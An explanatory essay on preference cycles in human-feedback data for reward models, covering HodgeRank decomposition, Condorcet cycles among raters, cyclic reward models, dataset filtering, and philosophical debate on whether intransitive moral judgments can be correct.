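HodgeRank measures how well a ranking fits instead of forcing one onto the data. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, find the scores s that come closest to the observed preferences by least squares. If Yᵢⱼ is the log-odds that reply i beats reply j, and wᵢⱼ is the number of verdicts on that pair, they minimize

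Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²

Whatever the scores can't explain is cyclic. Suppose ten raters compare the three replies, and A beats B 7 to 3, B beats C 7 to 3, and C beats A 6 to 4. The log-odds are log(7/3) = 0.85 for the first two comparisons and log(6/4) = 0.41 for the third. They add up to 2.10 around the loop, whereas a perfect ranking would give zero. Since all pairs have the same number of verdicts, least squares spreads that 2.10 evenly over the three comparisons:

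| Comparison | Verdicts | Log-odds | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7–3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 7–3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 6–4 | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

The squared log-odds total 1.60, and the cyclic part accounts for 1.47 of that, or 92 percent. The rest is a weak ranking of A first, B second and C third, with scores of 0.15, 0 and −0.15. According to those scores, A should beat C 57 percent of the time, but 60 percent of raters chose C.

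Deleting a comparison would hide all this. Removing the weakest arrow, from C to A, would leave no cycles in the data. But A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on the remaining verdicts would predict that reporting the colleague (A) beats staying out of it (C) 84 percent of the time, even though a 60 percent majority preferred staying out of it.

HodgeRank can't use log-odds for a unanimous result, because the log-odds of 10–0 are infinite. The collector must then use another measure, such as the difference in vote shares (which makes the example 93 percent cyclic). Ten verdicts per pair are also too few to establish that a cycle is real. If the verdicts are independent, the loop total of 2.10 has a standard error of about 1.2, so chance could explain it. With 100 verdicts per pair and the same percentages, the standard error would be under 0.4, and chance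 would be an implausible explanation.

The method can also locate inconsistencies in larger datasets. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who can't agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, raters' preferences among A, B and C might form a cycle even though the raters agree that all three are better than a reply that insults the employee. A developer could train on that agreement and leave the three good replies unranked.

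### A cycle among consistent raters

The same vote totals can come from ten raters who never contradict themselves:

| Raters | Ranking | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Report, talk, stay out | Honesty matters most |
| 3 | Talk, stay out, report | Loyalty to the colleague matters most |
| 3 | Stay out, report, talk | A private confrontation would be the worst of both |

Seven of the ten raters prefer A to B (the first and third groups), seven prefer B to C (the first and second), and six prefer C to A (the second and third). This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet paradox. No rater has made a mistake, so asking them again will reproduce the cycle, and weighting them by consistency will leave it unchanged. Deleting the comparison between C and A would discard the view of six raters.

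To tell a majority cycle from individual cycles, the collector needs to have the same raters judge all three pairs and record who gave which verdict. If different people judge each pair, a partial test is still possible. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three majority shares can't total more than 200 percent unless some raters are inconsistent. The shares in the example total exactly 200 percent. Three majorities of 80 percent would total 240 percent, which implies that at least 40 percent of raters gave cyclic answers, if the groups judging each pair are alike.

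How often majority cycles occur depends on how people disagree. If raters are equally likely to hold any ranking, the chance of a cycle among three replies levels off at about 9 percent as the number of raters grows. The chance approaches certainty as the number of replies grows. If raters mostly share a ranking, a larger pool makes a cycle less likely. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the chance approaches certainty as the pool of raters grows, which can't be true in general.

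A language model's choices can also contradict each other, as those of a divided group can. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using characters from the Moral Machine experiment. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed, the models were more inconsistent than any single ranking with random noise would allow.

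Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which a model draws one of several consistent rankings each time it answers. The mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for the pooled human data. It was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, whose answers also failed the single-ranking test, so mixtures can't explain all the inconsistency.

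### Models that keep the cycle

A reward model can represent a cycle if it stores more than one number per reply. Zhang and colleagues give each reply a vector, which in the simplest case is a point on a circle. The log-odds that one reply beats another depend on the angle between their vectors. If A, B and C sit 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of sin 120° = 0.87, or 70 percent of the time.

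This arrangement has trouble with a fourth reply that beats all the others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed vector size, some cycles leave no room for such a winner. Their own model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds that i beats j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic term

HodgeRank makes the same split, but here the model learns it from text and can apply it to replies that nobody has compared. A clearly better reply gets a high r, however the other replies compare with one another.

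The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do with a cycle, since no reply is best. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a solution from game theory, which is to find a mix of replies that no other mix would beat more than half the time. For the ten raters, that mix is A 40 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 40 percent. Choosing at random is an odd way to give moral advice, even if it might be a fair way to allocate a kidney, because one employee could be told to report a colleague while another with the same problem is told to keep quiet. A reply that presents all three options and the reasons for each may be better than any of them, but the method can choose it only if it is among the candidates.

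### What the repairs have achieved

Almost all tests of these methods use general preferences about coding, math, writing or helpfulness, so they show little about moral labels. Hu and colleagues had three small models choose among ten answers to each question. Combining their judgments without removing cycles gave an average score of 54.9 across five benchmarks, compared with 52 to 53 for each judge alone. Removing the cycles raised the score to 56.1, a smaller gain than the one from adding judges.

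Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed cycles from the comparisons before using them to train two chatbots. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the larger chatbot scored 52.9 with this method and 52.0 with the next best one. That difference is smaller than either score's margin of error, but the method also ranked first on average across all the benchmarks. Each reply's reward is its wins minus its losses after deletion. For the three replies, deletion would change the rewards from 0, 0 and 0 to 1, 0 and −1. The researchers regard the original tie as uninformative because they model cycles as mostly random error. If the ten raters are divided over honesty and loyalty, the tie is the more accurate summary.

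Developers of large datasets more often filter comparisons by agreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set under strict rules, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled similar comparisons, using the human-checked ones as examples. For the rest, the team kept comparisons that matched the predictions of its reward models or the verdicts of AI judges. The method doesn't look for cycles, and the final models use ordinary Bradley–Terry scores.

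The resulting models outperformed earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Human checking seems to have mattered most. In an early test, filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Reversing the labels of rejected comparisons and adding them back raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6.

Reversing a label is reasonable when a rater has marked a wrong sum as correct. On a moral question, reversing a label would record a rater as holding the opposite of their view because a model predicted that most people disagree with them. If the reward model has learned from the four raters who put honesty first, the filter will treat the verdicts of those who put loyalty first as mistakes.

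### Can a cyclic moral judgment be correct?

Some philosophers think that a cycle in one person's moral judgments needn't be a mistake. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), imagines a long series of pains. The first is two years of torture, and each later pain is slightly milder but lasts several times as long. Each step seems to make things worse, because a small drop in intensity can't make up for so much extra time. The series ends with one mosquito bite a month over an enormously long life. Yet almost everyone would say that the torture is worse than the bites. Temkin suggests that different things matter in different comparisons. Duration decides between similar pains, but no number of mosquito bites adds up to torture. If he is right, "better than" isn't always transitive.

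The philosopher John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, just as it is part of what "taller than" means. On that view, at least one of Temkin's judgments is false, however obvious it seems. Temkin can answer that height is a single quantity, and that his example calls into question whether goodness works the same way.

A psychological reply concerns how people reach the judgments in the middle of the series. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgements*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2019) asked people to choose between saving a larger group from a smaller harm and saving a smaller group from a greater one. About two-fifths of participants relied on similarity, which meant that when the two harms seemed about equally bad, they ignored the difference and saved the larger group. Someone who follows this rule through a series of ever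 milder harms and ever larger groups will choose the larger group at each step, but may save the smaller group when comparing the two ends, where the difference in harm is too big to ignore. That last choice completes a cycle.

Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that judgments made this way are untrustworthy. That is a good reason to doubt the small steps in Temkin's series, since ignoring a small difference a hundred times amounts to ignoring a large one. The steps could still be right, because a person can use a shortcut and reach the correct judgment. A collector can test for the shortcut by stating each difference in numbers or by asking raters to compare options further apart. If the raters' cycles then disappear, the shortcut probably caused them.

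People's moral judgments can also be very coherent. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 US adults a dilemma about a war in which bombing civilians would make the losing country surrender sooner and so save drafted soldiers. Participants answered 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, and could choose either extreme or something in between. The researchers counted a contradiction whenever a person's choices implied, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one outcome was both better and worse than another. Across three descriptions of who had supported the war, 71 to 78 percent of participants had no contradictions, whereas simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions.

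People who always spare the civilians can't contradict themselves, which raises those figures. But 58 to 64 percent of the participants who chose compromises also had no contradictions. Someone who always clicked on the middle option would usually have none either, but not everyone can have done that, because participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Guzmán's team presents the result as evidence against Greene's dual-process theory. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) write that Greene defended the theory's ability to explain compromises but didn't dispute that the compromises were coherent.

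The war dilemma varied only two quantities, and participants judged all its versions in about 15 minutes. A collector who finds many individual cycles in such simple data should suspect careless raters or a confusing question. Cycles are more understandable when the options differ in several ways, as the three replies do, because a rater may think of honesty in one comparison and loyalty in the next.

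If such a rater can still be reached, the best repair is to show them their three verdicts together and let them revise one, as with other conflicting judgments. A rater who keeps all three after seeing the conflict has given a considered answer. The collector can store that answer as a cycle and leave it out of any model that requires a ranking. This avoids recording a preference the rater declined to express.
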